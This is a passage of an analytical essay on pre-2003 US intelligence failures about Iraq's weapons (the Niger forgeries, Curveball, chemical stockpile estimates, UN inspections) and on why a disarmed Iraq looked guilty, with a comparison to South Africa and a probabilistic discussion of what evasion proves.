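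The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former US ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. But he also described a meeting in June 1999 with an Iraqi delegation that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. The trip weakened the claim that Niger had sold uranium to Iraq but left some reason to suspect that Iraq wanted to buy it.

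An Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome the documents behind the claim that Iraq had sought African uranium on 9 October 2002. State Department analysts doubted them within weeks. The CIA did not examine them for months, and on 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraq's search for the uranium. When the IAEA received copies, its staff immediately recognised them as forgeries. The signatures were false, officials had the wrong titles, and one document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its original reports on the uranium claim in early April, after the invasion.

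The Niger story mattered less in the estimate than in public debate. The agencies left it out of their key judgments, and only the Energy Department gave it significant weight. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a record of one offer of uranium, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi had turned down, citing the sanctions.

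### Curveball

The case for an active biological programme depended mostly on one Iraqi chemical engineer, whom US officials code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human-intelligence service distributed almost 100 of his reports without trying to find out whether he was reliable. US agencies had judged before he appeared that Iraq could have biological weapons, and by October 2002 they had "high confidence" that it did.

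Analysts believed Curveball because his accounts were detailed and technically plausible, and because three other informants, who had each supplied a single report, seemed to confirm them. US officials had identified one of the three as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so the estimate still included it.

There were other warnings about Curveball. The foreign intelligence service would not let Americans question him, partly because, it said, he spoke no English. An American who did meet him, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed badly hung over. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his mobile plants supposedly took. US analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

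In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. At a meeting on 19 December, one of the chief's subordinates argued against relying on him, but a CIA weapons analyst defended him and won the argument. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts before he used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he raised them with the CIA's director and deputy director just before the speech. The director denies it, and the deputy does not remember it.

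Curveball claimed he was at a mobile plant in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. Travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. CIA officers finally interviewed him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. It suspected that he had made up the story to obtain asylum. The details analysts had confirmed showed mainly that he had been to certain places, as his critic at the December meeting had argued.

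### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998, had found discrepancies in Iraq's declarations about chemical weapons. In July 1998 inspectors also found an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions in its war with Iran than outsiders had thought, which suggested that more were left over.

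US analysts counted material missing from Iraq's accounts as a stockpile, whereas at a reprocessing plant a gap in the accounts starts an inquiry. In 1999 they estimated that Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agent and could make another 200 from ingredients that were also missing from the accounts. By October 2002 their estimate of the stockpile had risen to between 100 and 500 tonnes. The upper figure reflected factors such as the size of Iraq's stocks before 1991 and its limited means of delivering them. The agencies also took gaps in the missile accounts as a sign that Saddam was hiding up to a few dozen Scuds.

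The alternative was that Iraq had destroyed the weapons and could not prove it, which is broadly what the survey group concluded. Either explanation fit the gap, so analysts needed other evidence to choose between them. Hans Blix, who headed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, similarly told the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) on 7 March 2003 that when items were unaccounted for, the inspectors needed credible accounts, "or the proscribed items, if they exist".

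Analysts thought satellite pictures supplied the extra evidence. From March 2002 the pictures showed trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. Some of the trucks were tankers of a type Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts concluded that the trucks were carrying chemical munitions. They then concluded that so much traffic meant the army already had these munitions, and then that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. Each step was uncertain, but the final estimate did not reflect the accumulated doubt.

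A later review by US imagery analysts found that the traffic was probably routine maintenance and supply. The apparent increase may not have been real, because the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts studying the trucks did not know how much coverage had grown. Curveball's claims about biological weapons also influenced this judgement. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Robb–Silberman Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left. They changed course because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

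### What the inspectors did and found

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, after a gap of four years. By the end of February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections, all without notice, at about 350 sites, 44 of them new, according to a summary of its quarterly report on the news site Scoop. Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts* reports that the IAEA had made 139 nuclear inspections at about 106 locations by 27 January. By 7 March the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had never inspected before.

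The last two figures come from the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the statement by its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, to the Security Council on 7 March. Inspectors had sampled air, water and soil, and had driven about 2,000 kilometres in three weeks with radiation detectors. Specialists in centrifuge manufacturing had studied the tubes. Iraq gave them design papers, purchase records and committee minutes, which they used to trace the rocket's specifications to measurements that Iraqi engineers had made before 1987 on a few imported rockets. The specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

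The IAEA also checked Iraq's imported magnets, which the American estimate had cited as another sign of a centrifuge programme. It found them in missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones, and none of the types Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge. ElBaradei added that Iraq probably knew how to make suitable magnets, so inspectors would keep watching. Overall, he reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

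Blix's report the same day was more mixed. Iraq was giving inspectors prompt access, with far fewer difficulties than UNSCOM had faced. The inspectors had looked for mobile biological plants and found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. Ground-penetrating radar had revealed no underground weapons facilities. The inspectors had established one violation. Iraq had declared its Al Samoud 2 missile as legal, but outside experts calculated that its range exceeded the permitted limit. Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of the missiles under supervision.

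But Blix did not report that Iraq was free of chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC still had a long list of unresolved questions about what Iraq had made and destroyed. It had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten had agreed to its terms. Blix estimated that the key remaining tasks would take months. He said he would rather have twice the good information about where to look than twice the inspectors. US agencies had little to offer him on chemical weapons. In November they had acknowledged in a classified paper that they had almost no information on the size or location of the stockpile they believed in.

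### Why the inspections changed few minds

Besides finding no sign of a nuclear weapons programme, the inspectors had undermined the evidence for one by showing that the tubes suited rockets and that the Niger documents were forgeries. Yet analysts at the CIA and the Army's center held to their view of the tubes until the invasion.

Analysts had come to treat failed searches as a sign of Iraqi skill. In a memo for a senior official about the mobile biological plants, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". By this reasoning, even a clean inspection supports the accusation. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the Robb–Silberman Commission that only word from a very well-placed and reliable source would have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme, so no number of site visits could have changed their assessment.

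Policymakers also had reasons to trust their own agencies over the UN. *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers for the CIA, suggests that policymakers deferred to the agencies on weapons because secret information and technical analysis seemed to give the agencies unique expertise. The same policymakers paid little attention to the agencies' forecasts of Iraqi politics after Saddam, which proved largely accurate.

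The Security Council had also set a test that Iraq could fail without having any weapons. Resolution 1441, of November 2002, required Iraq to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally, and actively". Blix told the Council that Iraq's recent steps were welcome and could be called active, but that three or four months into the new resolution they were not immediate. A government that considered slow cooperation a violation could take his statement as confirmation. ElBaradei, by contrast, told the Council in February that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*.

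Doubt about the chemical and biological findings was more reasonable. These weapons are easier to hide than enrichment plants, and inspectors had been back for only three months. That doubt was a reason to let them continue, but by then many officials expected a war. The intelligence officer responsible for the Middle East told the Robb–Silberman Commission that analysts already considered war inevitable while preparing the October estimate.

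### Poor collection and analysis

The Robb–Silberman Commission concluded that the agencies had collected too little information, failed to check their sources and let a reasonable suspicion become a presumption. The tubes, Niger and Curveball support this. Kerr and colleagues add that most of the information dated from before late 1998 and that nobody had tried to collect evidence that could test the basic premise. At about the time of the estimate, a CIA centre circulated a long list of things it did not know about Iraq's weapons programmes. The centre treated these gaps as details to fill in, and nobody took the length of the list as a reason to ask whether the programmes existed.

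Carelessness alone does not explain why nearly every mistake overstated Iraq's weapons, since careless analysts should sometimes understate them too. Other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had the weapons, but their agreement does not establish that the evidence pointed that way. The commission notes that the services had exchanged reports without identifying the sources, so some of the agreement may have come from relying on the same informants.

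The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), argued that better analysis would have lowered the agencies' confidence more than it changed their conclusion. His argument is convincing for the October 2002 judgements on chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied about both kinds and could not account for what it had made. Even the State Department's analysts, the most sceptical in the government about the nuclear programme, recorded no dissent on chemical or biological weapons. The commission came close to agreeing with Jervis when it wrote that the agencies should have been "less wrong".

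Jervis's argument is weaker for the nuclear programme. Without the tubes and the Niger documents, the remaining evidence was some purchases with ordinary uses, the reassignment of some scientists, and activity at a few suspect sites. By March 2003 the IAEA had investigated most of this at first hand. A careful analyst could by then have concluded that Iraq probably had no active programme, rather than just holding the agencies' view with less confidence. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a critical study of US intelligence on Iraq, points out that Jervis's book never mentions UNSCOM or the IAEA's Iraq team. The inspectors had some of the best evidence that the agencies' conclusion was wrong.

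### Political influence

The Robb–Silberman Commission found no evidence that political pressure had led any analyst to change a judgement, and every analyst it asked denied that this had happened. However, the analysts had an interest in denying it and were not under oath. The commission also had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

The commission's own report contains signs of a subtler influence. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, on grounds the commission considered flimsy. One of the department's analysts denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said managers rewarded the consensus view. Two analysts who pressed for corrections after the war said the centre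 had made them leave. This evidence helps to explain why agreeing with the majority was easier than challenging it, though it does not show that anyone ordered a false conclusion.

*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* traces the problem back to the end of the Cold War. It argues that US defence planners needed new enemies to justify large forces, that Iraq became the leading "rogue state", and that from the mid-1990s Washington was committed to removing Saddam. Under these conditions, the author argues, nobody seriously considered that the IAEA might have dismantled the nuclear programme. The author concedes that many of the relevant documents are still secret.

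The long history helps explain why officials were slow to recognise Iraq's disarmament, but it fits the timing of the error less well. Through the 1990s US agencies believed that Saddam wanted a bomb, but they repeatedly reported no firm evidence that he had resumed work on one, and in December 2000 they still thought he had taken no major steps. Their view of chemical weapons was similar, and in 2001 they still saw no evidence of large-scale production. If politics had dictated their conclusions throughout the decade, they would probably have accused Iraq sooner. Their assessments changed sharply between 2000 and 2002, after the reports involving Curveball, the tubes and the trucks. Political hostility did not produce this evidence, though it may have made analysts too ready to accept it.

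In Britain the dispute is mainly about what the government told the public. Herring and Robinson argue that the people who produced the September dossier knew it went further than the intelligence and deliberately misled by omission and distortion. Four official inquiries in 2003 and 2004 rejected or avoided that conclusion. The most critical, by Lord Butler, found that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. But it also found that a secret report, now known as Report X, had led to a stronger claim about chemical weapons production than the available intelligence justified. Herring and Robinson are right that these two findings contradict each other. In 2016, after their article appeared, the Chilcot inquiry found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

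Even if the government deceived the public about how strong its evidence was, ministers and officials may still have believed that Iraq had the weapons. Deception would explain why the dossier sounded so sure, but not why the intelligence services were wrong.

### Did 1991 cause an overcorrection?

The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the estimates, later observed that during 2002 analysts feared another surprise like that of 1991. In *Key Judgments*, the agencies cited the discoveries after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq could hide. Another shock came in the mid-1990s, when Iraq admitted to having made more than 30,000 litres of biological agent. Before the Gulf War, US agencies had thought it might have made up to 1,000. After such large underestimates, it was sensible to give more weight to the possibility of hidden weapons.

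But the analysts who rejected the nuclear interpretation of the tubes knew this history too. The Energy Department stood out because it knew how centrifuges worked and had looked up the rocket. The surprise of 1991 also cannot explain why the estimates rose so steeply a decade later. It seems more likely that it made analysts afraid of missing something again, so they accepted new evidence too easily. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the approaching war added to that fear. Analysts told the Robb–Silberman Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had.

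Analysts also drew too broad a lesson from the earlier failure. Before 1991 a clean inspection was weak evidence, because inspectors saw so little of Tuwaitha. In early 2003 inspectors could arrive anywhere in the country without notice, and they had spent years learning how the old programme worked. A clean result was now much stronger evidence, particularly about nuclear weapons, but many analysts treated it as though Iraq still chose which buildings the inspectors saw.

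## Why did a disarmed Iraq look guilty?

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons, but for much of the next twelve years it behaved as if it still had them. It got rid of records, kept inspectors out of buildings, and admitted to past work mainly when someone could already prove it. In 2002 analysts took this history as a sign that weapons remained.

After the invasion, American and allied forces captured many of the Iraqi government's files, including recordings Saddam had made of his own meetings. But researchers still disagree about why Iraq looked guilty. Some think Saddam wanted to keep his enemies guessing, while others think he was protecting himself from assassins and coups. Other explanations are that his officials could not manage an honest disclosure and that he expected punishment whatever he disclosed.

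### Destroying the proof with the weapons

*Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge project, as saying that Saddam ordered it to resume immediately after the war. Saddam changed his mind after Resolution 687, because defying it could have restarted the war. He agreed to let inspectors in and ordered his officials to destroy the weapons and conceal the work that had produced them.

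Hussein Kamil persuaded Saddam Hussein that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. In the spring of 1991, Kamil told Jaffar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, to leave out everything else. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

The plan had some logic, since a declaration that omits a store of shells becomes true once the shells are gone. A CIA study of the agency's own mistake, completed in January 2006, described this as making false statements correct "in a legalistic sense". Iraq's leaders expected a short inspection followed by the end of sanctions, but the inspectors were far more intrusive than they had anticipated. According to a passage of the study that Time reproduced, the leadership "appears to have panicked" and secretly destroyed much of what it had not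 declared, along with the evidence.

Iraq could not easily keep proof of the destruction, because the same papers would have proved what it had owned. For example, it had documents showing that it had used up or destroyed its Scud missile propellant, but it hid them because they also showed that before 1991 it had made its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn.

Officials worked hard to hide other traces. At Rashdiya, the centrifuge laboratory, Obeidi had to strip the building to its frame, remove the topsoil and build an exact replica in which no enriched uranium could be detected. Inspectors demanded either better answers about Al Atheer or the demolition of eight buildings there, and Saddam chose demolition.

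Obeidi at first saw these cover-ups as a way to restart the nuclear programme later. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that Saddam kept that option open for a short time after the war, so an inspector who suspected this in 1991 was right. By 1993, though, Obeidi had concluded that the inspectors had removed the machinery for building a bomb and that the deceptions were mostly a reaction to foreign pressure. Saddam may still have hoped to rebuild one day, but this leaves the question of why Iraq kept hiding things when it had so little left to protect.

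### Hussein Kamil's defection

In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories, which it had resisted for two years. It hoped the Security Council would lift sanctions at once, but the Council kept them in place. After another disappointing UNSCOM report in September 1994, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, which outsiders saw as preparation for a second invasion. In a recording from October, he told his advisers that the aim was to get sanctions lifted, presumably by offering to back down in return. The United States held the coalition together, and he withdrew the troops.

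The advisers met again in May 1995 to discuss how much to admit about biological weapons. Aziz favoured admitting that Iraq had once had a programme. He argued that France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions but could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamil warned that Iraq had not declared everything about its nuclear work either, but he advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq admitted to the programme but denied having filled any weapons.

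On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan, and soon talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Nobody in Baghdad knew how much he would tell them. Within a week the official who dealt with the inspectors had drawn up a list of the weapons work Kamil knew about, noting which parts Iraq had already declared. Iraq then admitted the rest, including biological warheads for Scuds and the crash effort to build a nuclear bomb.

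Officials also packed documents, computer disks, photographs and centrifuge parts into boxes and locked them in a henhouse on a chicken farm Kamil owned. According to Obeidi, a security officer hinted to inspectors on 18 August that they should look there. Iraq could now blame Kamil for hiding everything.

The CIA study called Iraq's admission a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and judged that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, the admission made Iraq look worse because it showed how well Iraq had lied. The UN had not suspected that Iraq had gone so far in making biological weapons. In November, Aziz told Saddam that they now had to prove they had destroyed 200 biological bombs, but four years earlier Iraq had destroyed many of the records that might have helped.

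UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden its programmes, and asked to enter military sites and Saddam's palaces. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. It gave way in November under threat of attack, then backed out again. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. In a recording from about late November, Saddam worries that his comrades might think he still has hidden weapons, and assures them that Iraq has nothing, "not even one screw".

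### Keeping Iran guessing

The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted people to wonder whether Iraq still had banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, thought that Saddam feared revealing his weakness to those he was trying to deter. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam and many other Iraqis believed that chemical weapons had saved the country in its eight-year war with Iran and had helped keep the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. On this view, Saddam disarmed enough to hope for an end to sanctions but left enough doubt to frighten Iran, and perhaps Israel and rebels at home.

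Saddam gave a similar explanation as a prisoner in June 2004, when he told FBI agent George Piro that fear of Iran was one of the main reasons he had misled the inspectors. The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, included the record in a collection on the war. The Archive warns that he knew he was speaking to an American interrogator and may have slanted his account. He may also have preferred to be remembered for a deliberate bluff rather than a failed attempt to placate the UN.

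*Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for this explanation in the recordings. In the meetings it quotes, Saddam and his advisers worry about what the Americans, the UN and the sympathetic members of the Security Council will do with each admission. The explanation also fits badly with what happened in August 1995, when Iraq handed over boxes of evidence that would help inspectors establish what it had made.

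Saddam told his advisers that the weapons were gone, which he would hardly have done if he was bluffing. The recordings are incomplete, though, and he could have kept a bluff to himself. He may have been glad that Iran was unsure without having planned it.

### Guarding the president

Another explanation is that Iraq was protecting Saddam. A list of former weapons sites could also be used as a list of bombing targets. After 1995 the inspectors were interested in the organisations that had hidden documents, some of which also protected Saddam from coups and assassins. To find out how Iraq had concealed its weapons, the inspectors needed to learn how his guards worked, and even a government with no weapons might refuse to allow that.

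Saddam Hussein had reasons to be afraid. In October 1998 the US Congress passed a law that made his overthrow American policy. Iraq accused Richard Butler, who had led UNSCOM since 1997, of helping the CIA eavesdrop. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN inspection teams to plant listening devices in Iraq.

This explains the obstruction of 1996–1998 well. It explains less about 1991, when Iraq burned records before inspectors had shown any interest in the palaces, and little about why officials hid papers on rocket propellant. *Sanctions with Inspectors* also has its strongest evidence in the later 1990s, especially after 1998.

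The CIA study similarly found that the agency's analysts had concentrated on searching for weapons and had thought too little about what else "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes an Iraqi government that had lied and could find no safe way to stop. Revealing more would confirm that its earlier declarations were false, which made an end to sanctions unlikely, but continuing to deny everything would also keep the sanctions in place.

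In a passage quoted by *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), the historian Gudrun Harrer describes a filament-winding machine, which makes strong tubes out of fibre. Iraq had failed to declare it, and the inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it. If Iraq had admitted to the machine at that point, the inspectors would have asked what else it had left out. Harrer thinks Iraq destroyed its credibility by habitually admitting only what inspectors would have found anyway.

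In the May 1995 meeting, Kamil worries that once Iraq has explained the biological programme, it will face demands about missiles the next day and nuclear work the day after.

Saddam also depended on officials he could not fully control, which political scientists call a principal-agent problem. An engineer, for example, might have kept some drawings in 1991 despite the order to destroy everything. Four years later, a new order requires him to hand over whatever he has. If he obeys, he reveals that he disobeyed the first time, and he does not know how Saddam will react. His manager, unsure whether the new order is sincere, may tell him to wait. To outsiders, their hesitation looks like a conspiracy to hide weapons.

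*Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's notice of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, states that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully. Braut-Hegghammer argued in a later lecture that it was still hard to make subordinates cooperate in 2002 and 2003, before the war, and that any new admission of past deceit would have strengthened the case for invading.

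Attempts to correct this could look suspicious too. According to OODA Loop's summary of a US military study, American intelligence read internal Iraqi messages from 2002 as orders to hide weapons, when they were about complying with the inspections. An order to clear a site of anything forbidden can sound much the same whether or not the site holds anything forbidden.

The recordings are good evidence of the leaders' dilemma but weaker evidence about subordinates. They mostly show what people said in front of Saddam, and an official who was ignoring his orders would not have admitted it to him.

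### Punishment either way

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) thinks Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. A threat works only if the target believes it can avoid punishment by complying. But the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise not to punish less believable, a problem Pauly calls the *assurance dilemma*. For example, troops near the border show that an attack is possible, but they may also convince the target that the attack will come whether or not it complies.

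The book gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies:

- The governments threatening it have several demands and may keep up the pressure over another one.
- Several governments or institutions can punish it, and one of them may refuse to stop.
- By complying, it may reveal something that makes them angrier.

All three applied to Iraq. Lifting sanctions formally depended on disarmament, but in March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The US Congress would have opposed loosening them substantially. Rolf Ekéus, the first head of UNSCOM, later reflected that his strategy required a believable promise of sanctions relief, which American leaders were politically unable to give. Iraq's 1995 disclosures did provoke more suspicion.

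Saddam held this view as early as August 1991, when he complained to his advisers that he had given up the missiles and the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had not received even "a piece of bread" in return. The complaint was misleading, because Iraq was still hiding much of what it had done. Later he told them that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". By late 1998 he was arguing that Iraq had met 95% of the UN's demands in three years and might spend another ten years on the remaining 5%.

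These remarks are useful evidence because he made them in private. But he was explaining his failures to people who depended on him, and he might have blamed the Americans in any case. Iraq's behavior before and after Kamil fled is stronger evidence. If Iraq was mainly afraid of revealing new information, it should have admitted far more once it assumed that Kamil had revealed everything, and it did. The threats against Iraq had not become more severe that summer, and international support for sanctions was weakening.

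But this comparison does not settle the argument between Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer, because a government caught in a cheater's dilemma would also confess once someone else had given its secrets away. The two explanations differ more on the remedy. If Pauly is right, foreign governments could have got Iraq to be more honest by promising relief they could deliver and by telling it what they already knew. Braut-Hegghammer's account implies that this would have helped, but that Iraqi officials would still have muddled the disclosure. The officials' behaviour after the August 1995 order suggests that she is right about that.

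Pauly's theory fits the autumn of 2002 less well. Saddam had less reason than ever to believe that compliance would protect him, so the theory predicts he would refuse inspections. Instead he let the inspectors back in. Hans Blix remembered the Iraqis making an "almost frantic" effort to find evidence and interviewees for his teams. Pauly concedes that this is "a test this book's theory fails".

The theory may still fit Iraq's decision to admit inspectors. Iraq had few weapons secrets left, so it had less to lose by admitting them than before, and it now faced the threat of invasion. Pauly allows that a target will gamble on compliance when the punishment is severe enough. But this makes the theory less informative, because it could then explain either compliance or refusal.

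Iraqis also disagreed about whether war was avoidable. In February 2003 Husam Amin, the official who had drawn up the list of Kamil's secrets, told Blix that nothing either of them did could stop it. *The CIA misread Saddam*, a 2004 press report in The Vindicator, quotes a former CIA officer whom a senior Iraqi had contacted shortly before the invasion. The officer believed the Iraqis "really thought they could cut a deal".

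The same report mentions that Saddam misjudged the Americans partly because he greatly overestimated the CIA's spying. This could have made the mutual misunderstanding worse. If he assumed the agency knew he had no weapons, he would have taken the US government's accusations for a pretext. According to the CIA study, captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former US inspector asked them after the war about old gaps in the accounts, because they had thought such questions were a ruse.

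No single explanation covers the whole period. Fear of what an admission would bring explains most of Iraq's behavior in the first half of the 1990s, and Saddam's concern for his safety explains much of the obstruction after 1995. Confusion among officials probably made Iraq look worse in both periods. The recordings give the least support to the explanation that Saddam wanted to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons, although he gave that as his reason.

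### How the CIA's analysts read it

American officials called Iraq's behaviour "cheat and retreat". In a lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said this view spread among inspectors and the main Security Council members in late 1991, and argued that Iraq could have done almost nothing afterwards to change it.

The CIA study *Misreading Intentions* examines how the agency's own analysts came to share this view. Pauly's text dates it to 2004, but an endnote in the same book gives 5 January 2006. The National Security Archive, which obtained the study's release, also gives the 2006 date. The CIA removed large parts of the study before releasing it.

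The paper concludes, in the text that remains, that most of Iraq's statements were accurate by the end of 1995. Analysts spent too little time considering that possibility because Iraq had deceived people for years and its outward behaviour had changed only slightly. They detected real deceptions but misread the reasons for them. The extracts Time published describe "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness that seemed to confirm that Iraq could still hide banned programmes.

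The boxes at the chicken farm contained a great deal that Iraq had denied having. An analyst could have read them as evidence that Iraq had now decided to confess, and also that it could keep a large secret for four years. Analysts were right that Iraq could keep such a secret, and this gave them good reason to trust its later declarations less. Their mistake was to give so little weight to the evidence that Iraq had decided to confess.

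Members of the Bush administration, including Vice President Dick Cheney, argued that defectors often revealed more than inspections did. *Sanctions with Inspectors* counters that Iraq itself released most of the documents after Kamil defected. His defection was useful partly because it removed the government's reason to keep quiet.

The paper deserves some caution, because an agency explaining its own failure has an interest in describing the other side as baffling. Its subtitle, *Iraq's Reaction to Inspections Created Picture of Deception*, puts much of the responsibility on Iraq. That is fair for the early 1990s but less fair for the new claims in 2002 about tubes and mobile plants, which came mostly from American analysis and an unreliable informant.

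### South Africa hid its past too

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and began work on a seventh. In 1989 President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them and join the NPT to help end the country's isolation. Pauly uses government papers to show that officials planned a cover-up much like Iraq's.

They knew that inspectors would detect traces of weapons-grade uranium at the enrichment plant, because even a three-year clean-up was unlikely to remove them all. So they decided to admit that South Africa had made the uranium but deny that it had turned any into weapons, which required destroying some records. They delayed joining the treaty until July 1991 and signing a safeguards agreement until September, when the uranium from the weapons was back in storage.

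South Africa was secretive partly because of what was happening in Iraq. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, recalled that South Africans feared becoming "another Iraq" if they confessed in 1991.

South Africa's first report to the IAEA listed several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium without explaining what it was for. A South African official who was present later compared the report to a corpse on the table with a dagger in its back, while everyone looked away. According to Stumpf, the inspectors never asked, so he never had to lie. Demetrius Perricos, who had led the first inspection in Iraq that year, later wrote with two colleagues that the IAEA had realised the uranium might have come from an abandoned weapons programme. But South Africa had no duty to declare the uranium's past purpose, and the agency's main task was to check whether the list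 of material was complete.

When inspectors checked the uranium balance at each plant, some uranium-235 appeared to be missing. They attributed the gap to poor measurement, because the operators had estimated the contents of waste drums from averages instead of measuring each drum. The IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing until 2010, after years of opening and measuring every drum.

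De Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. Inspectors visited the weapons plant the next day, and that July they watched workers fill in the shafts built for nuclear tests. They also checked the records of uranium sent to the arms manufacturer and found that all of it had come back. In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its weapons.

South Africa secretly disarmed, destroyed records and kept quiet about its weapons for almost two years after joining the treaty, yet this did not convince the world that it still had a bomb. Its circumstances differed from Iraq's in several ways, and with only two countries to compare, it is hard to be sure how much each difference mattered.

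The surviving records and uranium probably mattered most for the technical verdict. South Africa had kept enough paperwork for inspectors to trace its uranium, which they could also weigh. Iraq had destroyed many of its records, as well as chemical and biological agents, which left inspectors much less to measure. The contrast is partly due to the type of weapon. Even in Iraq, the IAEA was much more confident about the nuclear programme than UNMOVIC was about chemical and biological weapons.

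South Africa also had a much better reason to confess. It had built its bombs before joining the NPT, so it could admit to them without admitting that it had broken the treaty. Sanctions were being lifted too, and President George H. W. Bush ended the main American ones on the day South Africa completed its accession, once it had met conditions for ending apartheid as well. Iraq would have had to admit violating both the NPT and the terms that ended the Gulf War, and it could not expect anything in return.

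Inspectors' access to people is harder to compare. South African officials volunteered very little at first, but Stumpf reportedly had de Klerk's permission to explain the uranium's past use if anyone asked him directly. After March 1993, officials could discuss the weapons openly. Kamil had given Iraqi scientists the opposite instruction in 1991, and by 2003 few of those UNMOVIC approached would accept its terms for a private interview.

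Finally, the people judging the two countries expected different things. In South Africa, inspectors treated a gap in the accounts as a likely measurement problem and kept investigating it for years. In Iraq, American analysts counted gaps as stockpiles, and sanctions stayed in place while the questions were open. It was easier to be patient with a government that was dismantling apartheid than with one that had invaded its neighbour.

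But if South Africa had kept a weapon in 1991, inspectors who did not ask about weapons might well have missed it. Their restraint worked because South Africa had disarmed and eventually admitted its past weapons program.

### How much an evasion proves

How strongly evasive behaviour suggests guilt depends on how often innocent people in the same position are evasive too. People often treat it as evidence of guilt just because guilty people are evasive.

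Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a state is hiding weapons and that it has destroyed them. The state then blocks an inspection. The analyst believes that 90% of states with hidden weapons would do this and only 10% of disarmed ones. The probability of hidden weapons rises from 50% to 90%. If 80% of disarmed states would also block the inspection, it rises only to about 53%. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has enough cases to estimate the real ones.)

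The error grows if the analyst counts every incident as independent evidence. If the analyst judges each of five blocked inspections to be nine times as likely from a guilty state as from an innocent one, guilt will seem almost certain. At the more cautious rate, the five would raise the probability of guilt only to about 64%. Even that would be too high if all five had the same cause, such as an order to keep foreigners away from the president's guards.

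Concealment would be a strong sign of guilt in a country that might never have had a weapons programme, because an innocent country of that kind has no incriminating records to burn and no earlier lies to protect. But a country that has recently given up its weapons may have nearly as much to hide as one that has kept them. Iraq and South Africa had both disarmed, and both hid their past. Two countries do not establish how common such concealment is, but they show that an analyst cannot assume it is rare. It may also be common among people who have changed their views but would be penalised in a test for admitting the old ones.

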